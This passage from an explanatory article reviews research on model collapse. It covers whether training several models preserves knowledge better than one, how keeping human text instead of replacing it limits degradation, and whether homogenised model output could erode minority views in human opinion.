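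### Would a wider range of models help?

In December 2025, Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models preserve knowledge better than one. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. Divide a fixed set of Wikipedia text (0.8 million tokens) at random into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts, and train a copy of the same small model on each part.
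2. Have each model write continuations of the passages in its part.
3. Pool and shuffle the new text, deal it out equally, and train the models on it.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, each time measuring the models' average perplexity on Wikipedia text held back for testing.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data rather than a share of it, but it soon got worse. The group of 16 started badly and improved. A group of four had the best average over the ten rounds in both model families tested, OPT and GPT-2. With versions of the models almost three times as large, the best group size rose to 16.

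Each model in a large group trains on less text, so the advantage might have come from less exposure to bad data. Hodel and West tested this by training single models on less text, and found that less exposure couldn't explain the difference.

Their measure of diversity is less convincing. They set the effective number of models equal to the actual number, although the models all began as copies of one model and trained on random parts of one source. Given that Kohli's nine commercial and open models were worth about two votes, 16 chatbots on the market could be much less diverse than 16 independent models. A pair from different families did outperform a pair from the same family, which suggests that real differences between models matter.

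Perplexity doesn't measure viewpoints either. A model could get better at predicting ordinary Wikipedia sentences after losing every unusual claim, so the experiment doesn't show whether more views survive.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

Most of these experiments assume that new model-written text replaces the human text after the first round, and no other assumption matters as much. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on test stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

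They also explain the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. Replacement adds one unit of error each round, so the total after ten rounds is ten units. With accumulation, round *i* adds 1/*i*² units, so the total is 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds about 1.64.

Accumulation would also help preserve the lorry proposal. If all the old texts stay in the collection, the chance that ten generations of models never repeat it is only about 5%, and even then the original remains as one of 1,100 texts.

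Variety can shrink even when average error stays low. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied by gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. A minority argument could disappear in the same way while the main stances survive.

Accumulation is much closer to how companies train models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and that the leading companies already have large stores of human text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. But the human share of online text is falling, and nobody knows whether it will approach zero. Companies may also train on only a sample of the accumulated data. Researchers have run experiments in which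 the error levels off in that case, but they haven't proved that it must. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect average error to rise catastrophically, but they expect models to lose some rare material, and they can't say how much or how fast.

Text written by a person also doesn't always express an independent view. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article from its list. An AI detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, although the choice of films came from the model. The share of text that people write therefore overstates the share of ideas that come from them.

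### From model text to human opinion

Fadel and colleagues state that their findings are about prompted language models, not people. The agents couldn't look anything up and had no experience of the policies they discussed. The results are still a direct warning to researchers who use agents as a stand-in for the public. If 25 simulated residents all come to support the driving charge, that is no reason to expect that a real town would.

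The link between the training loop and human opinion is even less direct. For the loop to make people abandon a view, the view would have to vanish from models' answers, and people would have to have no other source for it and stop thinking of it themselves. Experience can lead people back to a view at any point. In the resampling example, if one new text in every generation came from a person who had thought of the lorry proposal independently, the proposal could never disappear permanently.

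Low-paid commuters will notice what the charge costs them even if no model mentions it. Views that people know only from reading, such as a minority interpretation of a distant war, are less protected by direct experience and are probably more at risk.
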